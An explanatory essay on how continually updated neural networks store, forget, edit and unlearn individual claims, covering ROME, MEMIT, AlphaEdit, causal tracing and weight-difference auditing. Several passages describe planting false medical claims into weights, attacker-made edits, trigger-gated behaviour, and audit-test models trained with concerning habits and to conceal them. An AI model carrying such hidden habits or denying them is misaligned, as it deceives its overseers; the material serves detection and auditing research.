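# Finding, tracing and undoing individual claims learned by continually updated neural networks

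## What it would mean to find, trace and undo one learned claim

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text, and everything the network learns goes into the same shared weights. Unlike a database, where a clerk can look up the row for a fact, see who entered it and delete it, a network has no separate record for each fact. There is no clean way to pick out one piece of information in the weights and delete it, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains for policymakers.

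The problem first drew attention through privacy law. European data protection rules give people a right to have a company erase their personal data, and since about 2016 researchers have asked what that right could mean for a model that has already learned from the data. The same problem arises whenever a model has learned something false, and it gets worse when the model keeps learning.

### How a network learns, and forgets

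Training works by gradient descent. The training program feeds the network an example, say a sentence with its last word missing, and the network produces a probability for every word that might come next. A formula turns the error into one number, the loss, which is large when the network gave the true word a low probability. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which tells the program how fast the loss would rise if any given weight rose a little. The program nudges the weights the opposite way and takes the next example. With $\theta$ for all the weights together, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step:

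$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

The formula is the same for every topic. Training on a sentence about aspirin changes many of the same weights as training on a sentence about Portuguese verbs, and a step that lowers the loss on one can raise it on the other.

Continual learning means training a model on a sequence of new material without starting from scratch each time. Each round of training is an update. After each update, engineers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and the next update starts from it.

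Continually updated networks have long been prone to catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities after later training. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, an online textbook chapter, describes a 1989 experiment in which a small network learned addition facts involving one, then those involving two. Learning the second set badly damaged its answers on the first, even though the first set of facts was still true. Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old material in with the new, or by penalising changes to weights that mattered before. Both methods also limit new learning, because a network learns by changing its weights.

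Forgetting is an unreliable way to remove a false claim. Later updates may sometimes erase it, but nobody chooses what they erase, so they can just as well erase true claims and leave the false one.

### Where a system can keep what it learns

A deployed AI system (a model plus the software around it) can learn without any change to its weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, classify the ways a system can learn by which part of it changes. Changes to the context window, the text the model has available while it answers, are the shortest-lived. A correction that a user types there affects the rest of the session and is lost when the session ends. Information lasts longer in an external store, where the system writes notes to a file or database and later loads them back into the context window. Claude's memory of its users works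 this way, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains for lay readers.

Other methods add or change weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while the main network stays fixed. The most common kind is a low-rank adapter, known as LoRA. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. Other updates change the main network's weights directly.

Anyone can read and delete a line in an external store, but a claim in the weights isn't stored as a separate line. Adapters fall between the two, because engineers can remove a whole adapter but may lose information they want to keep. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on turning changing text into adapter weights, warns that valid and invalidated information can become entangled in an adapter. A system can also use several of these places at once,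 so deleting a note about a drug doesn't remove a second copy of the same claim from the weights.

In late 2026, external stores are common. ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Claude Code takes notes on their preferences (Hornstein, *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*). Language models whose weights keep changing after release are much rarer. The clearest case is Composer, the model inside the coding tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Composer's developers turn users' reactions into a training signal, adjust all the weights, test the result and release it, as often as every five hours. Outside language models, *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data and found cost-related indicators more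 than 40% lower than with the alternatives. A July 2026 survey, *Memory for Large Language Models*, still lists lifelong memory at scale without full retraining among the central open problems.

### A false claim in the third of ten updates

Suppose a language model answers questions for the staff of a hospital group, and its engineers have updated it monthly for ten months, changing the main weights each time. The material for the third update was mostly sound, but a few pages included the false claim that aspirin is safe for all children. A child who takes aspirin after flu or chickenpox can develop Reye's syndrome, which is rare but can be fatal. The claim is now somewhere in the weights, along with what the model learned from seven later months of dosing guidelines and drug recalls.

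The aspirin claim comes from Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, who put false biomedical statements into the weights of language models. Over a test set of 1,025 such statements, the models became more likely to complete a sentence with the falsehood and less likely to complete it with the truth, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not change. This is good evidence that a model can learn a falsehood without a general performance check revealing it. It is weak evidence about how often a routine update teaches a falsehood by accident, because the researchers planted these claims on purpose.

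Withdrawing the aspirin claim from the hospital's model takes four pieces of work:

1. Find the claim. Someone has to discover that the model holds it, and if possible which weights carry it.
2. Trace its source. The engineers need to know that it came from update three, and from which pages.
3. Undo it, leaving the rest of what the model learned as it was.
4. Verify the undoing, with tests that would catch a claim that had merely gone quiet.

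Finding a learned claim is hard partly because nobody knows in advance to ask about aspirin. A model can also hold a claim more or less strongly. When Han and colleagues planted a false statement for each question in a set from the US medical licensing exam, the altered model's answers differed from the original's only 36% of the time. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a false claim.

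The four tasks are more independent than they seem. Engineers can undo the claim by retraining the model without the bad pages, but they may never learn which weights held it. They might also locate the claim in the weights without knowing which update put it there. The same supplier's documents could then teach it to the model again in a later update.

### Why the old checkpoint is not enough

If the engineers kept the checkpoint from the end of update two, they can remove the one claim about aspirin by loading it, assuming that nothing earlier taught the same thing. But this also discards everything sound in update three and all of updates four to ten. The hospital would be running a model eight months out of date.

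A false claim gets harder to undo the longer it goes unnoticed. At the fastest pace of checkpoints that Jackson and colleagues report for Composer, a claim that went unnoticed for thirty days would be 144 checkpoints back.

What the hospital actually wants is the counterfactual model, the one that the same training would have produced had nobody taught it the claim. Let $D_k$ be the material for update $k$, let $C$ be the pages that taught the claim, and let $T(\theta, D)$ be the weights that result from training on $D$ with $\theta$ as the starting point. The real history is $\theta_k = T(\theta_{k-1}, D_k)$ for all ten updates. The counterfactual history is identical up to $\theta_2$ and then leaves out the bad pages:

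$$\theta'_3 = T(\theta_2,\; D_3 \setminus C), \qquad \theta'_k = T(\theta'_{k-1},\; D_k) \quad \text{for } k = 4, \dots, 10$$

The target is $\theta'_{10}$. The updates have to stay in their original order, because order alone can change the result.

The engineers could compute it directly by loading checkpoint two, removing the bad pages and running eight updates again. That takes less computation than starting from nothing, but still a lot, and it requires all the old material. Feuerriegel notes that manufacturers often cannot keep theirs, because industrial machines produce too much sensor data.

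When a model learns from its own users, its answers affect its later training data. Jackson and colleagues try to train each version of Composer on data that the same version generated. If the hospital's model learned like that, updates four to ten would consist of reactions to answers from a model that had already learned the aspirin claim. The counterfactual model would have given some different answers and drawn different reactions, but no record of those exists, so more storage would not help. The formula above avoids this problem by holding the later material fixed. However, the claim may then survive in that material, for example in a transcript where the model recommended aspirin and a nurse approved.

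Since exact recomputation is so often out of reach, researchers ask whether a model that engineers have altered more cheaply at least behaves like the retrained one. This is retrain equivalence. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, define it through a distance between two models over $m$ test questions:

$$d(\theta_u, \theta_r) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\lVert \text{Pred}(\theta_u, x_i) - \text{Pred}(\theta_r, x_i) \right\rVert_2^2$$

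Here $\theta_u$ is the model after the attempted unlearning, and $\text{Pred}(\theta, x_i)$ is the list of numbers that model $\theta$ outputs for question $x_i$. Yu and colleagues take $\theta_r$ to be a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data. For the hospital's model, the counterpart of $\theta_r$ is $\theta'_{10}$. The unlearning succeeds if $d$ is no larger than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$.

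The definition compares behaviour and ignores the weights, which seems right, since networks with different weights can behave alike. But it averages over all the test questions, which can hide a failure to undo the claim. Suppose the test has 10,000 questions and one of them concerns aspirin for children. The altered model puts all its probability on "safe" and the retrained model puts all of it on "unsafe". That question adds 2 to the sum, so if the models agree everywhere else, the distance is 0.0002. With a tolerance of 0.001, the altered model would pass even though it still answers "safe". Verification therefore needs many questions about the claim itself.

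It also requires checking everything else, and an overall score can mislead here too. AI Engineer gives an invented example in which a model's average over three skills rises from 65% to 76% while one skill falls from 85% to 70%.

An engineer who had the retrained model to compare against would not need the altered one. Researchers can make the comparison on models small enough to retrain, but for a large deployed model they have to rely on the tests, because nobody has built a retrained version.

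### Removing a claim and suppressing it

Stopping the model from producing the sentence that states the claim would be far easier than undoing the claim. The engineers could add a filter that blocks the sentence, or train the model a little further until it declines to discuss aspirin for children. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression and distinguish it from removal, which eliminates the influence of the training data on the weights. A suppressed claim can still affect the model's other answers. If a nurse requests a fever plan for an eight-year-old with flu, the model might list aspirin, with a carefully calculated dose, without producing the blocked sentence.

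Removing a claim does not guarantee anything about the model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. A model retrained without any page that contains the number may still generate it, because it has learned so much about phone numbers in general. A parent could likewise get the answer that aspirin is fine for a child from the counterfactual model, if its other training material described aspirin mostly as a common household painkiller and seldom mentioned Reye's syndrome. Undoing a claim returns the model to what it would have learned otherwise, which may also be wrong. If the hospital wants the model's answers to include a warning about Reye's syndrome, someone has to train the model to give it, which changes the weights again and has its own side effects.

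Even the choice of what to remove is partly arbitrary. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could delete every copyrighted image of Spiderman it can identify and still leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. In the hospital's case, a page with the bare false statement is easy to classify, but a dosing table that gives a children's dose with no warning is harder, as is a forum thread in which a parent reports that aspirin worked well. Removing too little leaves the claim in the model, while removing every page on aspirin also removes what the model learned there about heart patients. Each choice of $C$ defines a different counterfactual model, so two teams could both achieve retrain equivalence and still produce models that give a parent different advice.

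## How updates write a claim into shared weights

The hospital's model learned the aspirin claim through many small changes to weights that it also uses for everything else. The simplest way of writing a single claim into one layer of a network is enough to show why later updates disturb earlier ones.

### A layer as a memory

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, or MLP, processes each token separately. The layer adds both results to the token's vector, which therefore accumulates information with each layer.

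The MLP contains two matrices, or tables of weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the second one as an associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The first matrix helps turn the token's vector into a key $k$, which represents a subject such as aspirin. The second matrix, $W$, turns the key into a value $v$, which represents what the model associates with that subject:

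$$v = Wk$$

To compute one entry of the value, the computer multiplies each entry in a row of $W$ by the matching entry of the key and adds up the products. It uses the same weights for every key.

Suppose engineers want the key $k$ to produce a new value $v$, and want to change the weights as little as possible. At present the key produces $Wk$, so the change $\Delta$ has to supply the difference: $\Delta k = v - Wk$. Take one row of $\Delta$ and split it into a part that points along $k$ and a part at right angles to $k$. The part at right angles has no effect on the output for $k$, but it makes the change bigger. The smallest change leaves it out, so every row of $\Delta$ is a multiple of $k$. Choosing the multiples that give the right output yields

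$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{\lVert k \rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert k \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of the key's entries. Mathematicians call such a change rank-one, because all its rows are multiples of one vector. For any other key $k'$, the same update shifts the output by

$$\Delta k' = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k \cdot k'}{\lVert k \rVert^2}$$

The product $k \cdot k'$ is zero only if the two keys are at right angles. If they aren't, writing to one key changes what the model retrieves with the other.

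Two weights are enough to show this. Let $W$ be a single row that starts at $(0, 0)$, so that each value is one number. Claim 1 stores the value 1 at the key $(1, 0)$. That key currently gives 0, so the update adds $1 \times (1, 0)$ and the weights become $(1, 0)$. Claim 2 stores the value 0 at the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. With the present weights this key gives 0.6, although nobody has taught the model anything about it. The update therefore adds $-0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8)$:

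$$(1, 0) + (-0.36, -0.48) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

Claim 2 now reads $0.6 \times 0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.48 = 0$, as intended, but claim 1 has unintentionally changed too, and reads 0.64 instead of 1.

The two weights could have stored both claims. Setting them to $(1, -0.75)$ gives exactly 1 for claim 1 and exactly 0 for claim 2. The update did not find these values because its formula uses only the new pair. A real layer has thousands of weights in each row and so can store more claims, but at most $n$ keys with $n$ entries can be at right angles to one another.

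### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing a chosen fact by a small, computed change to the weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues built an editor on the associative-memory account and named it ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. To make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, ROME works in three steps:

1. It runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the keys at the last token of the name.
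2. It searches by gradient descent for a value that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that token. A penalty discourages values that change what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. It writes the pair into $W$ with a rank-one change.

The change differs from the smallest one in a single respect. ROME minimises the average disturbance to other keys, which it estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text. If $C$ is the matrix that summarises how strongly those keys use each direction, the update is

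$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

When $C$ is the identity matrix, this is the formula for the smallest change. Otherwise, $C^{-1}$ steers the update away from directions that common keys use heavily.

Researchers used ROME to write 7,500 false facts, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The false answer became more probable than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers reworded the prompt. For neighbouring subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the original answer was more probable than the false one in 78.1% of cases before editing and 75.4% after. The edits work in only one direction, so storing that the Space Needle is the landmark in Seattle doesn't store that the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle.

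ROME writes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands together. It gives up the demand that each new pair come out exactly right and looks for the weights with the smallest total squared error over old and new pairs:

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and $R$ contains the difference between each new value and the layer's current output. $C_0$ represents the old keys, multiplied by a number that sets how much the update protects them. MEMIT also spreads the update over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). After MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model got 96.7% of them right. After ROME wrote the same facts one at a time, the model got 21.0% right, and its accuracy on unrelated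 facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) imposes a stricter condition, allowing changes only in directions that the old keys don't use, so that $\Delta k = 0$ for every protected key. In the two-weight example, claim 1 uses only the first weight, so only the second may change. Without the full method's size penalty, the update lowers the second weight to $-0.75$, and both claims are read correctly.

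Almost every direction in a real model gets some use, so AlphaEdit treats rarely used directions as free. It estimates use from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. A hospital's claim about an unusual drug interaction is therefore not guaranteed protection if its key is unlike any in the sample. After 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit's success rate was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, but the score for neighbouring subjects still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

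### What long runs of edits do to a model

When edits arrive one by one, the problem of the two keys recurs thousands of times. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), an early demonstration, reports that MEMIT's score for neighbouring facts in GPT-J declined continuously over a run of single edits. Even so, ROME forgot almost three times as many of its own earlier edits as MEMIT did.

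Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared writing facts one at a time with writing them all at once in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. On a Llama 3 model, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed within about 2,000 single edits, while a joint update still worked at 10,000. The difference therefore comes from computing each change without solving again for all the earlier ones, not from the number of facts.

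The same researchers derived a sequential update that gives the joint solution at every step. It stores the original weights and a running summary of all the keys so far, and uses both to correct the current weights each time a new pair arrives. In the two-weight example it gives $(1, -0.75)$. They also proved upper bounds on how large the weights can become after $t$ edits. The bound grows in proportion to $t$ for methods that don't account for earlier edits and with the logarithm of $t$ for methods that only protect them, but it stays constant for the new update. The guarantee assumes that keys and target values stay fixed, but editing one layer can change the keys that reach the next.

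With this update, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights still gave 91.3% of the new answers after 10,000 edits. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly, from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. But its score for keeping its original answers to unrelated prompts was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000.

Why the weights grow so much is the subject of *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). For the smallest-change update, the squared size of the matrix after edit $n$ is

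$$\lVert W_n \rVert^2 = \lVert W_{n-1} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v_n^{\text{new}} \rVert^2 - \lVert v_n^{\text{old}} \rVert^2}{\lVert k_n \rVert^2}$$

In the two-weight example, claim 2 replaced 0.6 with 0, so the squared size fell from 1 to 0.64. Real editors usually write a value larger than the one they replace, because it has to be strong enough to change the model's answer. Larger weights then make the editor write still larger values, so the weights grow roughly exponentially. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that the size of one GPT-J matrix rose from 105.51 to 20,946.66 over 10,000 edits.

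Rescaling each new value to a length typical of the unedited model breaks this loop. Across several models and editors, it raised average editing success from 51.9% to 89.3% and delayed the decline more than fourfold. The edits still do harm. After a full run of 20,877 edits on Llama 3, the score for neighbouring subjects had fallen from 89.8% to 60.4%.

Directions change as well as size. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that some directions in a model's internal vectors normally carry very little signal, so even a small edit is large by comparison. Over a long run of edits, these directions drift. The simple account with fixed keys then fails, because a subject may no longer produce the key under which an editor stored a fact about it.

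### Why ordinary training spreads a claim further

The hospital's model learned the claim about aspirin through ordinary training on text, not through a ROME edit. Ordinary training spreads further than an edit, but not because gradient descent follows a different rule inside a linear memory. If the loss is half the squared error at one key, a training step adds $\eta(v - Wk)k^{\top}$ to the weights, and with $\eta = 1/\lVert k \rVert^2$ this is exactly the smallest change that makes the memory return $v$ for $k$.

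Ordinary training usually changes every layer, including the matrices that produce the keys, so a subject that the text never mentions can end up with a different key. It also computes a loss at every token. From the sentence "Aspirin is safe for all children", the model learns to predict "safe" after "is" and "children" after "all", and the vectors at those tokens depend only partly on aspirin. An editor like ROME writes at the end of the subject's name and takes other keys into account through $C$. Ordinary training has no such term unless engineers mix in old material or add a penalty.

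Meng, Bau and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with ROME. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL taught the false fact every time, but the original answer for neighbouring subjects stayed ahead of the false one in only 40.4% of cases, compared with 75.4% for ROME. In GPT-J the figure for fine-tuning was 10.3%. They fine-tuned just one layer, so the number of layers changed can't fully explain the damage to neighbouring subjects. Capping how far each weight in GPT-2 XL could move raised the figure for neighbouring subjects to 70.3%, but the new fact then came through in only 48.7% of reworded prompts, so this crude limit protected the neighbours partly by teaching the fact less well.

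The spillover can reach subjects unrelated to the text. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model that was trained on one passage containing the colour word "vermilion" and then used the word for human skin, polluted water and sand. The model had previously given other answers with high certainty. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a model that learned the false claim that mammals came to earth 79 million years ago and then produced "79" for their running speed and DNA content. Facts that conflicted with what the model had already learned had this effect more than mundane facts or random jumbles of words did.

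An engineer who knew only that the third update was about aspirin would have no reason to look for this kind of damage. Some of the damage may be lost knowledge rather than a new falsehood. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the false answers that follow training on unfamiliar facts to the model forgetting facts it already had. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) propose reducing such forgetting with sparse memory layers, in which each update changes only a few slots.

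### Facts taught one after another

Editing experiments show how one computed change affects later ones. Among experiments with ordinary training, the one in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) most closely matches the hospital's monthly updates. They taught a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one at a time. For each fact, they trained a new low-rank adapter and merged it into the main weights before starting on the next.

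One of the facts was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when it cools below −10 °C. The researchers asked for the fact and also asked questions that required using it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, only the right conclusion counted, while under lenient grading, stating the fact was enough.

One study trained a model either on the same statement repeated in two fixed formats or on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. Just after training on the repeated statement, the model's lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points above its strict score, so it could often recite a fact but not use it. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

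After training on all twenty facts, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

It would be natural to conclude that varied examples store a fact more securely. A further experiment suggests otherwise. The researchers taught one fact in either style, followed by ten others in either style, and tested the original fact:

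| Training for the original fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The style of the later training made an average difference of 37.6 points, while the style of the original training had no clear effect. If this carries over to the hospital's model, how the engineers ran updates four to ten strongly affects whether it still states the aspirin claim in month ten.

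O'Neill and colleagues point out that training on one repeated sentence moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples. Larger changes cause more forgetting, which is a simpler explanation for part of the result. The facts were also deliberately strange, and even training on varied examples lowered accuracy on a small set of unrelated test questions from 81.0% to 62.3%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how forgetting depends on later training than of how much forgetting a carefully run update would cause.

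The two-key account suggests keeping successive updates at right angles to reduce forgetting. The researchers tried a version of this by penalizing overlap between the inputs that successive adapters respond to. The overlap fell by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to establish a benefit. This suggests that something other than overlap between adapters causes most of the forgetting here. It doesn't refute the account, because the overlap was tiny to begin with (0.0076 on a scale from 0 to 1) and these adapters changed only attention weights.

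Newer facts may interfere with older ones without erasing them. The researchers looked at 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. In the median case, the statement of the fact kept 69% of the gain in log-probability (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text) from the original training. Of the wrong answers, 68.8% contained material from a fact taught later. This evidence is indirect because it rests on the probability of a single sentence per fact, and nobody showed that the answers were recoverable. Still, the hospital's engineers couldn't treat a failure to mention aspirin as proof that later training had removed the claim.

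### Where facts sit

Updates easily disturb one another, so it would help to know which weights hold a given claim. ROME's designers chose where to edit by causal tracing, a method that runs the model three times. The first run uses an ordinary prompt, such as a question about where the Space Needle is. The second corrupts the subject's name with random noise, which makes the correct answer less probable. The third repeats the corrupted run but restores a single internal vector from the first. If the correct answer becomes much more probable again, that vector carried important information about the fact.

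Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The researchers also restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs over a range of layers. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

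Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, then tested whether the location tracing gives for a fact predicts where editing it works best. They used ROME to edit 652 facts in GPT-J, trying different layers for each. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Edits in early-to-middle layers worked well even for facts that tracing placed elsewhere. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where location might seem to matter more, but tracing still added at most about 3 percentage points to the variation explained.

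Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds its output to the same running vector, so a strong enough change in one layer can outweigh another's output. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the old fact was in the edited layer, and it may leave the old fact where it was. The tests covered short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion weights, so larger models could differ.

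*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls the evidence that MLPs store facts strong, but some of that evidence comes from successful edits, which Hase and colleagues give reason to discount. Evidence that doesn't depend on editing also suggests that MLPs store facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) finds that attention patterns stay fairly stable when a model learns new facts by fine-tuning, and reproduces the effects of such training in a toy associative memory. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applies causal tracing to Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, and finds almost the same pattern of locations both times.

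These findings do not rule out storage outside the MLPs. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) cites work that places some facts in attention layers. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) tests newly learned facts more directly, by putting selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original while it generates an answer. It identifies two pathways by which a model retrieves what it learned in fine-tuning. The MLPs are therefore a sensible place to start looking for the aspirin claim, but finding it in one layer would not show that other layers do not also store it.

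## Finding out what a model has learned

The simplest way to look for a false claim is to ask the model questions and check its answers. This works well for a claim that somebody already suspects. If a pharmacist at the hospital worried about aspirin, a few dozen reworded questions would probably show whether the model recommends it for children. But nobody there has a reason to ask about aspirin over anything else the model learned in update three. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* that earlier methods for detecting edited facts also start from a list of facts that someone may have changed, an assumption they call highly impractical.

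A program can test a model with more questions than a pharmacist could, and it doesn't need a particular suspicion to start from. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) let a GPT-5 agent send up to 50 prompts to each of 33 specially trained models. Each prompt also went to the version of the model from before that training, so the agent could compare answers. The agent identified the broad subject of the training for 39% of the models and earned a high grade for detail on 1%.

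A hospital could run many more than fifty prompts, but more prompts help only if some touch the right subject. Even then, a model may reveal what it has learned only under conditions that the prompts don't meet. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to bring up a topic such as basketball only when the user's message began with a certain code. Guesses based on twenty ordinary questions scored an average of 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

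Researchers have therefore tried to work without a list of suspected claims, either by inspecting the model's weights and internal vectors or by training the model to describe what it has learned.

### Naming an edited fact from the weights

EditScope, a method from Youssef and colleagues, is for someone who has downloaded a model in which an attacker may have changed a fact with an editor like ROME. This person has the edited matrix but not the original, and doesn't know what the edit was about. An edit has three parts. If it changes the chancellor of Germany from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz, the subject is Germany, the relation is "chancellor of", and the new object is Merz. EditScope tries to name the new object, in four steps:

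1. The researchers take a clean copy of the same model and edit one fact at a time, saving the edited matrix and the new object each time. They use 600 of these pairs for training.
2. They add five meaningless tokens to the model's vocabulary and use them as the input every time, so the input gives no hint about the fact.
3. They insert a saved matrix into the model, run the model on the five tokens, and adjust the other weights in one layer until the output is the new object. The inserted matrix itself stays fixed. They repeat this for all the training pairs.
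4. To examine a suspect model, they insert its edited matrix and read the output.

In ordinary training the text changes from example to example. Here the text never changes, and the matrix serves as the input.

Across four language models and two versions of ROME, EditScope identified the right object for 88.5% to 99.7% of new edits, and for 85.5% to 99.7% of edits with relation types absent from its training set. For MEMIT edits, its accuracy was 91.2% on one model and 66.2% on another, and for AlphaEdit edits it was below 3% on both models tested.

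Youssef and colleagues attribute EditScope's high scores on ROME to overfitting, because ROME makes the new object so much more probable than it needs to be that even a meaningless prompt easily draws it out. EditScope's failure on AlphaEdit fits this explanation, since AlphaEdit confines its changes to rarely used directions and leaves the object less prominent. EditScope therefore works better on edits that overfit than on more careful ones.

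EditScope also names only part of the claim, the object. If someone had used ROME to write the aspirin claim into the hospital's model, a perfect answer from EditScope might be the single word "safe". The researchers trained a separate classifier to pick the relation from a list of 30, but neither EditScope nor the classifier names the subject. The classifier was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL but only 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for their baseline.

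An easier task is to tell whether anyone has edited a matrix at all. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits any matrix $M$ into rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is the size of a piece, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the directions it writes to and reads from. A ROME edit is a rank-one matrix, and in GPT-2 XL it nearly coincides with the largest piece of the edited matrix (a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). In Llama 3 the similarity is 0.20, and the edit is spread over several pieces. The researchers removed up to fifteen of the largest pieces, one after another, and counted the different continuations the model gave for each of 100 unrelated passages. An edited GPT-J averaged 2.46 per passage, and an unedited one averaged 1.37.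 The gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.84 versus 1.36. Removing the largest pieces can also reverse some edits.

None of this applies directly to the hospital, where ordinary training changed every matrix a little. But the hospital's engineers have the earlier checkpoint, which Youssef and colleagues assume is missing. Subtracting checkpoint two from checkpoint three gives exactly the weight changes that update three made.

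### Turning a weight difference into words

Each layer adds to a vector that the model finally converts into words, so one could try converting the main directions of a weight difference into words too. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tests this on three adapters trained on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first in some layer and direction. Because the search covered so many layers and directions, finding a command word was weak evidence of what a particular adapter had learned.

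*svd on weight differences for model auditing* describes a cruder use of the same decomposition that works surprisingly well on some models. The method is to keep only the largest rank-one piece of each matrix of the weight difference, then audit the simplified model. The test models came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models that each have one of 14 concerning habits, such as excessive deference to users or opposition to AI regulation, and have had further training to stop them admitting it. Half learned their habit from synthetic documents and half from transcripts of conversations. Auditing the simplified models exposed the habit in 85% to 98% of cases if they had learned it from documents, but in only 18% to 38%, close to the baseline, if they had learned it from transcripts. The same habit can therefore be much easier for an auditor to read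 from the weights of one model than from those of another.

*LoRAcles* introduces a more flexible tool, a language model that takes an adapter's weights as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The training data needs no human labels. The developers train an adapter on a few documents, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents from the adapter's weights alone. In one example from the published data, the question is what the model was trained to know or do, and the answer describes practical advice on managing asthma.

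The *LoRAcle* model card for a version with 30 billion weights explains how numbers from one network become input for another. This model has 48 layers. In each layer, the software looks at seven kinds of matrix and extracts the 16 strongest directions of change from each, which makes $16 \times 48 \times 7 = 5{,}376$ vectors. Every vector has 2,048 entries, exactly as many as the vector for a token inside the model, so the model can process it as it would a word. The software writes a row of placeholder tokens and adds one direction to each, near the start of the network:

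$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the placeholder's own vector and $\hat{v}$ is the direction rescaled to length 1. The user's question follows the placeholders, and a trained adapter turns the whole sequence into an answer.

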